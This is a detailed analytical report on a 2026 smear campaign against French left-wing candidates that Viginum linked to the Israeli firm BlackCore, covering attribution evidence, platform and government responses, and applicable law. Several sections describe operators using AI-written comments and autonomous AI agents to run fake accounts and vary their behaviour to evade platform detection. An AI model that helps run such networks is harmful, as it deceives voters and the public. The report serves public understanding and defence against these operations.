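Meta says influence-for-hire companies were among those using AI-generated video, but it does not say that the Israeli network used it. The "Sophie" video in the French campaign needed only a camera and ordinary software.

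AI could not supply old accounts. A profile created in 2012 is valuable because of its age, and the only ways to get one quickly are to buy it or steal it. The market for accounts is large. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts from Pakistan that it thinks someone was storing for later use. In another case, operators in France and Spain used profiles that seemed to come from account farms, which create accounts in bulk for sale. That network relied on freelancers who were probably working for Russians.

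People also did the physical work in France, such as putting up the leaflets in Marseille. Somebody had to choose the candidates to attack and make up the accusations against them. A language model could have helped with the accusations, but there is no evidence that one did.

The mistakes give a rough idea of how closely people were checking the output. Viginum suspected a translation error behind the French comments under Angolan government posts, but wrong software settings are more likely, because current language models write good Portuguese. Anyone who looked at the page would have noticed the French in seconds. The misspelling of Delogu's name looks more like a human typing error.

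At one minute per comment, one person could have written all 338 comments on the three French pages in under six hours, and the roughly 1,400 comments about Scottish politics in about three working days, so AI saved little labour there for a firm with paying clients. Running more than a thousand accounts every day would take far more time, so the saving across the whole network could be large. AI also let the operators work in French, English and Portuguese without hiring someone fluent in each, which may have mattered more than the time saved.

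### STOIC, two years earlier

Meta had already removed a network in 2024 that it thought used AI to write some of its comments. STOIC, a political marketing and business intelligence company in Tel Aviv, ran the network. CTech's *Meta shuts down Israeli network pushing AI-generated propaganda in U.S. and Canada* describes accounts that posed as Jewish students, African Americans and other local people. They posted mostly about the war between Israel and Hamas, and commented under posts by news organisations and politicians, including members of the US Congress.

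| | STOIC, 2024 | Israeli network, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook accounts | 510 | 215 |
| Instagram accounts | 32 | 1,044 |
| Facebook pages | 11 | 4 |
| Followers on Facebook | Fewer than 500 | About 32,500 |
| Followers on Instagram | About 2,000 | About 248,000 |
| Countries targeted | 2 | 8 |
| AI-written comments | Some, in Meta's estimate | Mass-produced by an automated system |
| Company Meta named | STOIC | None |

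The Israeli network of 2026 was much bigger on Instagram than STOIC's and had many more followers, but AI may not be the reason. Meta caught STOIC's network while it was still building an audience, whereas some accounts linked to the 2026 network had been active for about a year. STOIC also bought likes and followers from Vietnam, and the 2026 operators could have bought followers too.

A clearer change is in where the fake accounts commented. STOIC's accounts commented on other people's pages, where real users sometimes replied that the comments were propaganda. In the Mother-Child arrangement, the fake accounts commented on the network's own posts, so a new reader would find a friendly discussion already under way. The 2026 operators used both approaches, if the network that commented on Scottish politicians was theirs.

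STOIC's operators kept adding accounts, apparently from account farms, as Meta removed them, but they were short of accounts that could avoid removal. Mike Dvilyanski, Meta's head of threat investigations, said at the time that AI had not really affected the company's ability to detect such networks. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that the researcher Marc Owen Jones and the Digital Forensic Research Lab had flagged more than 160 of the network's accounts before Meta announced the removal. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI also identified STOIC as being behind much of the activity.

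### The operations OpenAI reported in October

OpenAI can see some of the work behind these operations before anyone publishes it. On 8 October 2026, it announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind one Iranian and one Russian operation. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), an AFP report published by Al-Monitor, describes both.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from Western countries, and offered long articles under their names to real publications. OpenAI found almost 100 such articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. They dated from July 2025 to October 2026, so the operation lasted at least fifteen months. For the operators, this seems a better use of AI than writing comments, because an editor who accepts an article gives it an audience that already trusts the publication, and they do not need hundreds of fake accounts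 to promote it.

The Russian operators set up a research centre in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation. They employed local people who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know they were working for a Russian group. Like the leaflets in Marseille, the centre needed people who were physically there.

Although the accounts' writing was good, it did not hide where they came from. One invented journalist claimed to be an American freelancer, but Instagram's public information showed that his account was in Iran. TikTok accounts connected to the French campaign and the false charity also showed locations in Israel.

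### Can platforms still catch them?

Meta argues that investigators can still detect influence networks that use AI. Its own investigators look at how accounts behave and how they are connected, and better-written comments don't change either of these. Meta says it found the networks in its August report through such signals, which are hard to hide completely even with AI. It also thinks that human and technical bottlenecks still prevent operators from automating everything.

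This evidence does not show how many networks Meta's methods missed, because Meta can only describe the ones it found. One of the nine case studies also began with outside help, when Meta reviewed information from OpenAI about a fake Russian think tank.

The Angolan accounts are another reason for doubt. Some joined their first groups in May 2025, and all 48 were still active when Viginum published its study in June 2026. By then Meta had told Reuters that it had removed the network. If the 48 belonged to it, Meta had missed dozens of accounts that outsiders could identify by their shared names, habits and groups. The August total may include them, but some had by then been active for over a year, which is long enough to run an influence operation.

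Influence operations that use AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks on their own, may also be harder to detect. A New York Times investigation, reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), describes campaigns from Iran, China and Israel that used them. According to US officials, the agents handled every stage, from opening fake accounts to coordinating their posts. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* quotes Kyle Crichton of Georgetown University, who told the Times that agents can "blend in and look more like a human user". An agent could vary when an account posts and whom it follows, which would make Meta's behavioural signals less useful. Meta said in August that it had not yet seen criminals and influence operators use agents on a large scale, but that defenders would probably not keep their advantage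 indefinitely.

So far, the agents have faced the usual shortage of accounts. One of the Israeli campaigns came from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its co-founder told the Times that it had bought 10,000 accounts but only about 1,000 worked, and that the comments its agents left to boost engagement were not very successful. He had a reason to play down the effort, since IntelEye denies running influence campaigns and calls this defensive research. A US official put the number of accounts in the thousands. Even 1,000 working accounts would be nearly as many as Meta removed from the whole Israeli network in August.

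Better AI does not reliably bring a bigger audience either. The fake Russian think tank had analysts with matching AI-generated photographs, videos and research papers, but it had about 200 Instagram followers. An Iranian network of 35 accounts that mostly shared political memes had about 79,400. Meta told Axios that even this network produced "meaningful but limited" engagement (*Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*). In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of influence campaigns but thinks it is still uncertain whether they change public opinion.

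There is therefore a strong case that AI makes these operations cheaper. Ordinary readers see one comment at a time, so AI also makes fake accounts harder for them to recognise. The evidence is mixed on whether platforms find the accounts harder to detect too, and much may depend on which models operators choose. The Israeli network used an AI platform's API, so the company behind that platform had a chance to notice the traffic and cut it off. The agents in the Times investigation ran on Chinese models that anyone can download and run on private computers, where no AI company can see what the models write or switch them off.

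## Who ran BlackCore and who paid: what the evidence shows

There is strong evidence that the same people ran the operations in France and Angola. Those people were probably BlackCore. There is almost no evidence about who the clients were for the operations outside Angola.

### Did the same people run the French and Angolan accounts?

Viginum's case depends on fake accounts that crossed from one operation to the other:

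- Two avatars that the operators used in France, and later gave Israeli names, liked posts by four of the 48 Angolan avatars.
- An Angolan avatar called Carlos Fernandes had previously been Alex Dupuis, a French name.
- Another Angolan avatar was once called Ana Dos Santos. An X account with a very similar name replied to the Sud Radio post about L'Alternative 2026, and Viginum thinks the two may have been a pair.
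- Some Angolan avatars commented in French under Angolan government announcements.

Viginum's lists contain another possible overlap between operations, which its analysts do not discuss. At least four of the 39 Facebook accounts in the French set had Portuguese names. The account numbers show that one of them, "Margarida Lopes", joined the group for Muslims in Marseille on 23 February 2026. Portuguese surnames are common in France, so the name would not have looked strange there. But the operators usually gave their French avatars names like Martin and Dupont, so they may have taken these from a stock they had made for Portuguese speakers.

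The lists also give the same account number to another of these Portuguese-named avatars and to a page attacking Guiraud. This is probably a copying mistake, because Viginum marks the avatar as still active and the page as gone. If the number were right for both, it would link them very directly.

These numbers are small, and a common supplier could explain some of them. Two unrelated operators who buy accounts from the same seller will both get profiles with odd histories. A seller that reuses accounts for many customers could explain why two other Angolan avatars had also gone by names that look West African and South Asian, and why a group of accounts posing as Ukrainians reacted to some of the same posts.

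The French comments in Angola are harder to explain this way, because whoever runs an account chooses which language to post in. A supplier might have written the comments as well, but then it would have been doing much of the operator's job in both countries.

Viginum writes only that a single operator "could" be behind both operations. Meta, using its own data, also tied an African operation to the French campaign. A shared operator seems likely because the two findings rest on different evidence, even though each link is minor on its own.

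### The signs of Israeli involvement

Some image files on the L'Alternative 2026 website had Hebrew characters in their names. On the invented Islamist group's website, Viginum found traces of an account with Canva, a graphic design service. The account had a Hebrew team name and was apparently based in Israel. It seems to date from 14 September 2025, the day the website's domain was registered, so it was probably created for this job.

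The TikTok account of the invented Catholic nationalists also had an Israeli location. An old audio file suggests it was once called "Ireland Real News". From November 2024 to June 2025, it published dozens of English-language videos depicting terrorist attacks in Europe. They carried the slogan "The West is next", which pro-Israel circles had promoted since October 2023 to present Israel as the West's only defence against Hamas. Viginum found similar traces of a second supposedly Irish account, also in Israel.

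None of this is conclusive, and a file name is particularly easy to misread. It may come from a designer who didn't know what the picture was for, or from a copied template. The author name on nine of the French campaign's images is not Hebrew and could well belong to a freelancer. Anyone who wanted to blame Israelis could also put Hebrew letters in a file name.

BlackCore's logo file contained a personal name in Hebrew, and Viginum found a Facebook profile that it says could match. This is limited evidence of who ran BlackCore, because two people can share a name, and the person who drew the logo may have done no other work for the company.

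Account locations are better evidence, although operators can disguise their connections and Viginum got the TikTok locations from outside lookup tools. Most of the campaign's accounts did not appear to be in Israel. Of the 16 X accounts in Viginum's list, 11 showed only "Europe", three the United Kingdom, one France and one Switzerland. Two other TikTok accounts showed the United Kingdom.

The few Israeli locations are more informative than the European ones because they are more likely to be mistakes. An operator pretending to be French has an obvious reason to fake a European location, but not an Israeli one. Someone could have faked the Israeli locations to frame Israelis, but they would have had to start long before the French campaign and also mislead Meta, which used its own data to trace the network to Israel.

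Viginum concluded in its study that a foreign actor was at least indirectly involved. Dhiver was firmer, telling Pédech that the technical evidence establishes that the actor was in Israel. That actor could be a company, a few freelancers or a government office, so her statement doesn't show whether the Israeli state was involved.

### From the fake accounts to BlackCore's server

The public evidence connecting the French avatars to BlackCore includes a chain with six links:

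1. Avatars from the French set liked posts by Angolan avatars.
2. The page "Politizando Angola" joined the same Facebook groups as the Angolan avatars.
3. A logo with that name appeared in a video on a TikTok account about Africa.
4. Viginum found the TikTok account through a telephone number on the false Gaza charity's website.
5. The charity shared a mail server with a domain that also held a copy of the avatar generator.
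6. That domain shared a British server with BlackCore's page of sales proposals.

The more links a chain has, the less likely it is that all of them are sound. If each of the six links had a 90% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that all six were sound would be about 53%.

Other evidence involves fewer links. The accounts that commented on the charity's posts behaved like those on the French pages, a connection that does not depend on the first four links. BlackCore also had a page about training the Angolan government, the same government that the Angolan avatars praised. The most direct evidence is from Meta, which tied the operation in BlackCore's own documents to France in a statement to Reuters. That evidence does not depend on any of the servers.

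The British server is the weakest part of the public evidence, because unrelated customers can share a server or use it one after another. Simple website builders can host huge numbers of customers on a few IP addresses. A freelance developer may also keep projects on one rented server for several clients who have never heard of one another.

Two details make coincidence less likely. Viginum found only three domains on the address besides BlackCore's page, and one was a misspelling of BlackCore's name. Companies often register misspellings to catch visitors who mistype their names, so someone using the address was probably acting in BlackCore's interests. The websites on these domains also disappeared after the press articles in May. The same people may have owned them, although a company wrongly linked to a scandal might also take its pages down.

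### Galacticos AI, Iron Mind and a law firm

The server is linked to companies that, unlike BlackCore, legally exist. Most of the evidence about them concerns who wrote or hosted software, and none of it shows that they ran fake accounts in France.

Galacticos AI, whose name was on a login page for the avatar generator, has denied any link to BlackCore. Viginum concludes that Galacticos may have developed the tool, but a developer could also have reused an old page without changing the title.

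The name of the server's database suggested a connection to a second Tel Aviv company, though Viginum calls that connection only possible. Someone acting through this company registered Galacticos's website in April 2024, so it and Galacticos had at least done business together. The second company's executives, too, have denied any link to BlackCore.

Iron Mind is included because another copy of the avatar generator appeared on a section of its domain for software in development. The company behind that domain is registered in Sweden and dates from 30 October 2025. Its founder also runs firms in Britain and Sweden that sell online influence services, mainly through automation, including a product that automates LinkedIn comments.

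Some of the fake accounts that commented on the charity's posts had also commented on the entrepreneur's posts on X. They belonged to the network that later targeted Scottish politicians. This is the most suggestive evidence about any of the firms, because it concerns the fake accounts themselves. But the network may have been a commercial commenting service, and the entrepreneur could have been an ordinary customer. Viginum does not accuse him or Iron Mind of running Rokh Solis.

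Viginum lists 30 LinkedIn accounts that reacted to BlackCore's only post there, and 26 of them also reacted to a post by a Tel Aviv law firm. The accounts claimed to be in places as different as Singapore, Lisbon and New York, so the overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The law firm's address is also the official address of both Galacticos and the second Tel Aviv company.

The most likely explanation for the overlap is that someone got reactions for both posts from the same source. A marketing contractor could have done this without the law firm knowing, and the source may have had hundreds of other customers. The shared address is even weaker evidence, since companies commonly use their lawyer's address for official mail.

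All this makes it plausible that BlackCore belonged to the same business circle as these firms. It could have been their customer, a name that someone in the circle used, or an outsider who happened to share a developer with them. Viginum says that, because of the number of companies involved, it cannot determine with enough confidence which private company was behind Rokh Solis or exactly what role it played.

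### What Viginum says about Yigal Unna

Yigal Unna is a former head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, which is responsible for the country's cyber defence. Before that, he worked in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, and in the Shin Bet, the domestic security service. Viginum calls him "a central figure" in the group of companies around BlackCore.

Viginum bases this on his time at the directorate and his earlier posts in the two services. It also describes his business ties to Galacticos. In October 2022 he founded Cygun, which supports young cyber companies and lists Galacticos AI among them on its website. Photographs from September 2025 show him at a reception at the law firm, apparently representing Galacticos.

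Viginum therefore reports a business link between Unna and a company whose name was on a login page, but does not say that he ran an influence operation, ordered one or knew about one. Its study includes no reply from him, Galacticos or Iron Mind, a weakness in a document that names people and companies in connection with a smear campaign.

Monnier and Roulot (2026) go much further in *Ingérence étrangère*, an article for the French news site Blast. A caption beside their passage on Unna refers to the angel behind BlackCore and the campaign against LFI. They also attribute the operation to former members of Israel's cyber services and people close to those services, and blame "proxies" of Benjamin Netanyahu's government.

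Viginum's evidence does not support this. It connects one former official to one company that his business supports, and that company's connection to BlackCore is uncertain. Many founders of Israeli technology companies had careers in Unit 8200, so his background is a poor reason to suspect the state.

### ELNET and the accounts that shared its posts

ELNET is a pro-Israel organisation that promotes closer ties between Europe and Israel and is a registered lobby in France. Of the 16 X accounts on Viginum's list, 12 had shared posts by ELNET or by Agir Ensemble, a campaign that ELNET launched after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. Some of the Facebook avatars had also reposted ELNET's videos.

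Anyone can share a public post without asking its author. The Facebook avatars that reposted ELNET's videos also reposted material from the National Council of Evangelicals of France, and nobody suggests that the council ordered a smear campaign. Operators need to give an avatar something to post, and they can use other people's material for free.

The X accounts look more like an attempt at amplification than camouflage. Viginum says that most of "Sophie's" last remaining followers belonged to a network devoted exclusively to relaying ELNET and Agir Ensemble, which is a lot of effort for camouflage alone. Somebody may have paid for it, but the payer could have been a sympathiser, another organisation or a contractor with a target to meet. The operators may also have done it unpaid because they agreed with the message.

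Monnier and Roulot accuse ELNET, in the full title of their article, of trying to smother LFI's candidates. ELNET did not answer their questions, which is not an admission. Viginum uses the shared accounts only as a sign that a foreign actor was involved, and does not name ELNET as an operator or client.

### How sure each source is

Stargardter (2026) reported that Viginum presented its findings as BlackCore's "alleged" actions around the world. Other sources use stronger words, but sometimes about different claims.

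| Source | On the operator | On the client |
|---|---|---|
| Viginum's study | An Israeli company was probably behind the French campaign | No client identified; BlackCore seems to have dealt directly with Angola's government |
| Dhiver, interviewed by Pédech | An actor in Israel, whose methods may resemble BlackCore's | Beyond the reach of open-source methods |
| Citizen Lab | BlackCore ran the Angolan course; its campaigns in France are "alleged" | The trainees were government employees |
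| The Jerusalem Post, carrying Reuters | BlackCore is "suspected" | No client named |
| Monnier and Roulot | BlackCore, through "proxies" of Israel's government | ELNET blamed in the title |

The Citizen Lab states its conclusions more confidently than Viginum, partly because it studied a different case. Its researchers had BlackCore's records from Angola and could check them against Facebook, while Viginum started with anonymous French websites and tried to trace them to a company.

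The sources are also less independent than they look. Reuters reported in May that French authorities suspected BlackCore. Libération wrote that its own information confirmed this, and that state services had attributed "all or part" of the operation to the company. In June, Viginum wrote that articles in Reuters, Libération and Haaretz had confirmed its conclusion about BlackCore. Where the articles repeated the state's own suspicions, they could not independently confirm that conclusion.

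The press added its own evidence. Reuters had BlackCore's documents and Meta's answer, and Guiton and Benjakob traced the servers. Those findings deserve weight. A news agency, two newspapers and a French state service all named BlackCore, but they should not be counted as four separate attributions.

BlackCore probably ran the French campaign. The combined evidence from Meta, the documents and the accounts makes this more than a suspicion, but another firm in the same circle could have run the campaign with shared tools.

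### The client in Angola

The evidence that BlackCore had a client is much stronger for Angola than for anywhere else. BlackCore's own web page referred to training for the government, and the Citizen Lab's evidence from the course suggests that state employees attended. If they did, the government presumably agreed to it, since the course lasted more than three months.

However, agreeing to a course doesn't show who paid for it, and the evidence on payment is the weakest part of the Angolan case. The ruling party or a business ally of the government could have paid, or BlackCore could have offered the training cheaply to win a larger contract. Under most of these possibilities, the client would still be someone close to the government.

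The client for the 48 avatars that praised the government, some of which were active months before the course, is less clear. Monnier and Roulot write that, according to Viginum, the operation had worked for the Angolan government, but Viginum offered this only as a hypothesis. *Uíge* (2026), by the Angolan news site Maka Angola, is more careful. It says the signs of a link "demand answers", but notes that Viginum could not identify the accounts' sponsors.

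The same article discusses an Angolan law that targets fake accounts, bots and coordinated campaigns. If an Angolan ministry did hire BlackCore, the government was paying for the kind of activity it wanted to outlaw.

### Who might have paid for the French campaign

The French case has no evidence comparable to the Angolan course material. Viginum says it found no evidence establishing who the clients were or where they came from. Even if it had traced the campaign to another country, accusing that country's government would have been a separate decision. In a hearing published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a speaker said Viginum's analysis of an operation's methods is part of a process involving several ministries, which may end in attributing the operation to a foreign power.

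Israel's embassy in Paris denied intending to interfere in French politics, according to the Ukrainian news site 112.ua. An embassy would say this whether or not it was true, so the denial is weak evidence. But nobody has published evidence that an Israeli official commissioned the campaign.

The most natural explanation for the campaign is hostility to LFI's position on Gaza. The operators attacked three pro-Palestinian candidates, ridiculed Delogu with a fake calendar for Palestine, and used accounts that had promoted pro-Israel material. They had also been publishing anti-Muslim videos in English since late 2024, so that theme predated the French election. A pro-Israel client would explain all of this, but the operators could also have held those views themselves and acted without a client.

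A French political rival is another possibility, since opponents gain directly from a smear shortly before a vote. The campaign covered Marseille, Toulouse and Roubaix, and its map included 108 left-wing candidates. A rival in one city would have had little reason to pay for attacks in the others, so someone with a national interest in weakening LFI would fit better. No published evidence identifies such a person or party.

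The fake advertisements in Toulouse don't help identify a client either. Monnier and Roulot report that Viginum could not connect them to Rokh Solis. If the advertisements and Rokh Solis were separate, at least two groups were trying to damage Piquemal during the same election.

If BlackCore was the operator, money must have been part of the motive, because the company sold these services. The profit-seekers who worry Dhiver earn money from advertising or platform payments. The French campaign clearly wasn't meant to make money that way, since its pages had almost no readers to show advertisements to and the operators paid to place a press release. The income would have had to come from a client or from later sales.

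The operators might also have run the French campaign at their own expense, as a demonstration for future clients. Brillant acknowledged that there might be no sponsor, which is consistent with this explanation. It would explain why nobody has found a client, but not why the operators prepared for so long and then chose these particular candidates. An operator who only wanted a demonstration could have picked an easier target and inflated the numbers.

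The campaign did not need a state's resources, so the client could have been a government, a small organisation or one wealthy person. The campaign used a few cheap websites, recycled accounts, some leaflets and a paid press release. BlackCore's fee would have been the main expense, and nobody has published its prices.

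## How governments, prosecutors and platforms responded

French officials warned voters about the fake accounts six days before the first round, but did not publish a full report on the campaign until June. Platforms removed many of the accounts. No court is known to have held anyone responsible.

### What French voters knew before they voted

On 7 January 2026, France set up a network of public bodies to protect the municipal elections from foreign digital interference. *Rapport sur la campagne en vue des élections municipales* (2026) lists its members, including Viginum and its ethics committee, the interior ministry, the campaign-finance commission and the report's publisher, Arcom, which regulates broadcasting and online platforms in France. They met weekly and published a bulletin after each meeting, even when Viginum had found nothing.

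The bulletin of 9 March, the day Le Monde exposed the campaign, reported a group of apparently fake websites and accounts denigrating candidates in Toulouse and Marseille. A later bulletin added the Facebook pages about the candidate in Roubaix. Nicolas Roche, who chaired the network as secretary general for defence and national security, said its members informed the parties and candidates before publishing anything. He was speaking at a closed hearing on 28 April, transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires culturelles et de l’éducation* (2026).

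Voters could therefore learn that fake accounts were spreading the accusations, but not who ran them. Brillant, Viginum's head, told the same hearing that his analysts can sometimes link an operation to a known group in six hours, while identifying a new group can take two and a half months. Outside elections, Viginum prefers to let an operation run so that it can trace the source. During the campaign it published early, which seems the right choice, because a warning in March was more useful to voters in Marseille than the operator's name in June.

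### The dispute over the report

Roche told MPs in April that the network's full report would come out in May. On 20 May, Le Canard enchaîné reported that the report had been redacted and shelved. The weekly also claimed that Viginum had given France's intelligence services a fuller document on BlackCore and that nobody had yet opened an investigation into the firm, according to *L’État renâclerait à faire la lumière sur les ingérences israéliennes* (Cérez, 2026).

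Piquemal raised the story in parliament that day. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, replied that the government was hiding nothing and would publish the report, but he gave no date.

Dhiver, Viginum's deputy head, had already revealed part of its findings that morning. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2026) records her telling a hearing open to the press that a private company based in Israel was involved and had mainly targeted LFI. So the government was not keeping the Israeli link secret, though it had little to gain from doing so after Reuters had named BlackCore a week earlier.

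The government published the report on 11 June. LFI had been demanding it for weeks, according to franceinfo's *Faux sites, accusations trompeuses contre des candidats* (2026). Nobody outside the government can compare the report with earlier drafts, so the claim about redaction remains unresolved. But the technical study published the same day named companies and a former senior Israeli official, so officials can't have cut everything sensitive. The delay could have come from the slow work of tracing a new operation, political hesitation or both.

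LFI also suspected a double standard. Its MP Arnaud Le Gall said in April that governments find it easier to blame a hostile country than a friendly one. He noted that officials had attributed an attack on a Paris candidate to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation, but had blamed nobody for the attacks on his colleagues. Roche answered that Viginum already knew Storm-1516's infrastructure well, which is a good explanation for the faster attribution.

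The cabinet appoints the secretary general, so an opposition party had to trust a government appointee to decide when to publish a report about an attack on the party. Roche acknowledged that the network's independence was an open question for 2027. He mentioned copying the commission that oversees presidential campaigns as one option.

### France's request to Israel

At the press conference on 11 June, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said France had asked Israel to explain BlackCore's actions and to help find out who might have ordered the smear campaign. Israel's embassy confirmed to Stargardter that France had made the request, and said it was waiting for details from the French investigation so that Israel could conduct its own.

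Israel's help could matter a lot because Israeli investigators could seek company, telephone and bank records that Viginum cannot obtain. Neither government appears to have announced any result by early December.

Lecornu spoke of a private group and did not accuse the Israeli state. Brillant had told MPs that proof of who was responsible had to come from others, notably the intelligence services.

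### Criminal complaints and the election challenge

Delogu first complained to the Marseille police on 2 March. On 18 May, his lawyer filed a complaint with an investigating judge there, using a procedure that makes the victim a party to the case. Delogu alleges offences including defamation, threats, digital identity theft, online harassment, election fraud, foreign interference and criminal conspiracy.

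Two days later, Nuñez told parliament that judicial action was under way, while Le Canard enchaîné reported that there was no investigation of BlackCore. Both could be right, since a judge can receive a complaint without anyone investigating a particular firm. No prosecutor appears to have announced a criminal investigation of BlackCore since then, and there is no public record of charges. Roche mentioned proceedings before the Paris prosecutor's office in April, but he was answering a question about the big technology platforms.

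French judges pursue influence campaigns when they can reach the suspects. La Lettre's *Ingérences étrangères* (2026) reports that a lobbyist, an MP and a journalist are under formal investigation in a separate case of suspected foreign interference. A second judge joined that case in October. The BlackCore complaint has no publicly identified suspect in France.

Piquemal's challenge to the Toulouse result, now before the Conseil d'État, does not depend on identifying a suspect. An election judge asks whether something distorted the vote and, as Roche explained, weighs its effect against the margin, which in Toulouse was more than 13,000 votes.

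Judges sometimes annul elections over smears. *Les élections municipales en passe d'être annulées dans plusieurs grandes communes* (Lemarc, 2026) reports that a tribunal annulled the vote in Montargis in September because the winner had spread a defamatory video between the rounds. The judges in that case knew who had spread the video and when, whereas the candidate's lawyers in Toulouse still have to show how many local voters saw the material.

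One of the lawyers, Xavier Sauvignet, said La Dépêche had told them its website displays advertisements 22 million times a day. That figure covers all advertisements on the site, so it doesn't show how often the fake ones appeared.

### Scotland, the United States, Togo and Angola

Responses outside France were much more limited. In Scotland, Swinney and the SNP condemned the activity, and Swinney called on the UK government to act. When Reuters published its report on 11 June, Scottish election officials, the New York police and the US cyber defence agency (CISA) had not answered its questions, and the FBI had declined to comment. Reuters had sent its questions that same day, so the lack of comment shows only that the agencies had no answer ready. No British or American investigation of BlackCore appears in the sources on the affair.

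The governments of Angola and Togo did not immediately reply either. Angola's law against false information online took effect on 4 August but was not a response to BlackCore. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2025) was already criticising the draft in October 2025, months before the course for government employees began.

### What the platforms did

Roche said the platforms cooperated better during the election than they usually do. He thought the weekly bulletins had helped, because companies dislike being publicly criticized for being slow. He also said the platforms and the registry for French web addresses had quickly disrupted the main operations. However, Rokh Solis was only partly disrupted, since about half of the accounts that had spread its material in Facebook groups were still active in June.

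Meta is the only platform known to have published a count of the accounts it removed from the Israeli network. Neither Roche nor Arcom gave removal figures for the other platforms.

| Platform | French-speaking moderators | Cooperation with Arcom | Known action on the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | 606 | Held meetings; supplied named contacts | Meta removed 1,259 accounts and four pages |
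| TikTok | About 550 | Held meetings; supplied named contacts | Detected part of the French operation |
| LinkedIn | A few dozen | Held meetings; supplied named contacts | None known; BlackCore's own page disappeared in May |
| X | Not disclosed | Attended group meetings but declined individual ones | Probably suspended most of "Sophie's" followers |

The platforms supplied their own moderator numbers, and none planned to add moderators specifically for the municipal elections. These numbers have little bearing on the BlackCore accounts, because moderators mostly judge individual posts rather than networks. Brillant said only TikTok and Google's YouTube had given Viginum access to their data through an API, and only for advertising.

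### Which laws could apply to a seller

Several French and European laws could apply to an operation like this, but they require very different evidence. Most descriptions below follow Arcom's summary.

| Law | Who could face action | What someone must prove | Difficulty in the French case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Whoever published the accusation | That it alleged a fact damaging to the victim's honour | Identifying the publisher |
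| Electoral code, article L. 97 | Anyone using false news, slander or other fraud | That it diverted votes or made people abstain | Hardly anyone seems to have seen the material |
| Press law of 1881, article 27 | Anyone publishing false news or forged documents | Bad faith, and actual or likely disturbance of public peace | Low reach makes a disturbance harder to show |
| Electoral code, article L. 163-2 | Whoever can stop the content spreading | Misleading claims, spread deliberately, massively and by artificial or automated means, that could distort the vote | Does not cover municipal elections |
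| EU Digital Services Act, articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms | That the platform failed to assess or reduce risks to elections | Does not apply to the seller |
| EU AI Act, article 5 | Companies that supply or use an AI system | Deliberately manipulative techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision | Showing that fake comments were that powerful |

Ordinary offences such as defamation and identity theft seem the most promising, because prosecutors would not have to show that the operation changed any votes. An identity-theft case could cite the letter in Delogu's name that "Delogu for Palestine" displayed. But prosecutors would need a defendant, and BlackCore is not known to exist as a legal entity. Viginum's conclusion, which it qualified with "probably", would not be enough for a conviction. To convict a client, prosecutors would also need evidence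 of what the client ordered or knew.

Roche wants parliament to change both articles of the electoral code. He called the penalties under article L. 97 "ridiculous", but raising them would not make it easier to prove that a false story diverted votes.

His other proposal, extending article L. 163-2 to all elections, would be more useful. A candidate could ask a judge to stop the spread of false claims, and the judge would have to rule within 48 hours. The candidate might not need to know who was behind the claims, since the aim is to stop them from spreading. Delogu's complaint cites this article, which did not apply to his election. Even if it had, the judge might have decided that the spread of such obscure pages was not "massive".

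The Digital Services Act puts pressure on platforms rather than sellers of influence operations. Brillant cited a coordinated network of 25,000 fake accounts as an example of the "systemic" risk that platforms must address. The network Meta removed was about a twentieth of that size, so it would make a weak case on its own. Regulators would do better to show a pattern of failures across many networks. Arcom also points out that the act is meant to reduce risks over the long term, not to deal with single incidents during a campaign.

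Governments could use sanctions, without a criminal trial, to freeze a seller's assets or bar its staff from travelling. But officials would have to name a person or organisation and defend the evidence in court if the target appealed. In 2024 the EU created a sanctions programme for destabilising activities, but designed it for Russia, so it would not cover an Israeli contractor with no proven Russian client.

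### Tougher measures and free expression

Removing accounts has not stopped determined operators. Viginum attributed 77 operations to Storm-1516 in a May 2025 report and had counted more than 160 by April 2026, even though it kept flagging them and platforms kept acting. Better detection may explain some of the increase. Still, if operators can replace lost accounts cheaply, it makes sense to target the businesses that supply the operators. Dhiver described companies that sell batches of SIM cards for verifying fake accounts and software for running those accounts centrally.

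Roche argues for acting during a campaign mainly to avoid what happened in Romania, where a court annulled a presidential election after foreign interference. A court order against a group of fake accounts is a much smaller intrusion than making millions of people vote again.

Sylvie Josserand, an MP from the National Rally, questioned whether the threat justifies the response. She cited a Viginum report from September 2025, according to which people in France spend only 0.16% of their media time on false information. She also asked how anyone could judge whether European measures were proportionate without evidence that disinformation changes votes.

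The low reach of Rokh Solis supports her point about mass persuasion. But a national average is a poor measure of pressure on particular people. Brillant gave the example of an Azerbaijani campaign about New Caledonia, whose fake accounts got only a few dozen views but probably hardened the positions of some independence leaders.

Deciding what counts as misleading is harder. Brillant estimated that about 80% of operations exploit true material and 20% invent something. A law against false statements would therefore miss most operations, while a law against misleading ones would give officials wide discretion to judge political arguments. It is safer to look at how accounts behave, such as whether hundreds of followers joined on the same day, because anyone can check that regardless of what they think of LFI.

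Viginum concentrates on behaviour, and Roche said it is not a "ministry of truth". But France's legal test also covers whether content is inaccurate or misleading, so Viginum's analysts have to judge some content. Until early 2026, they could collect data only from social networks with more than five million visitors a month. The government then removed that threshold and let Viginum keep data for longer, while giving the ethics committee more oversight. The changes will help analysts find operations that start on small forums, but they may also collect more posts by ordinary people.

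The effect of Angola's "fake news" law depends heavily on who decides what is false. In *Angola’s “fake news” law reveals a fear of the truth*, Maka Angola welcomes the law's rules on bots and fake accounts but warns that an administrative body can declare content false and that appeals are possible only after the content is removed. The president appoints the board of the regulator that enforces the law. Fines can reach about 20 million kwanzas for individuals and 40 million for organisations. Legislators dropped the draft's separate prison terms of up to ten years, but courts can increase the penalties for existing offences by up to half.

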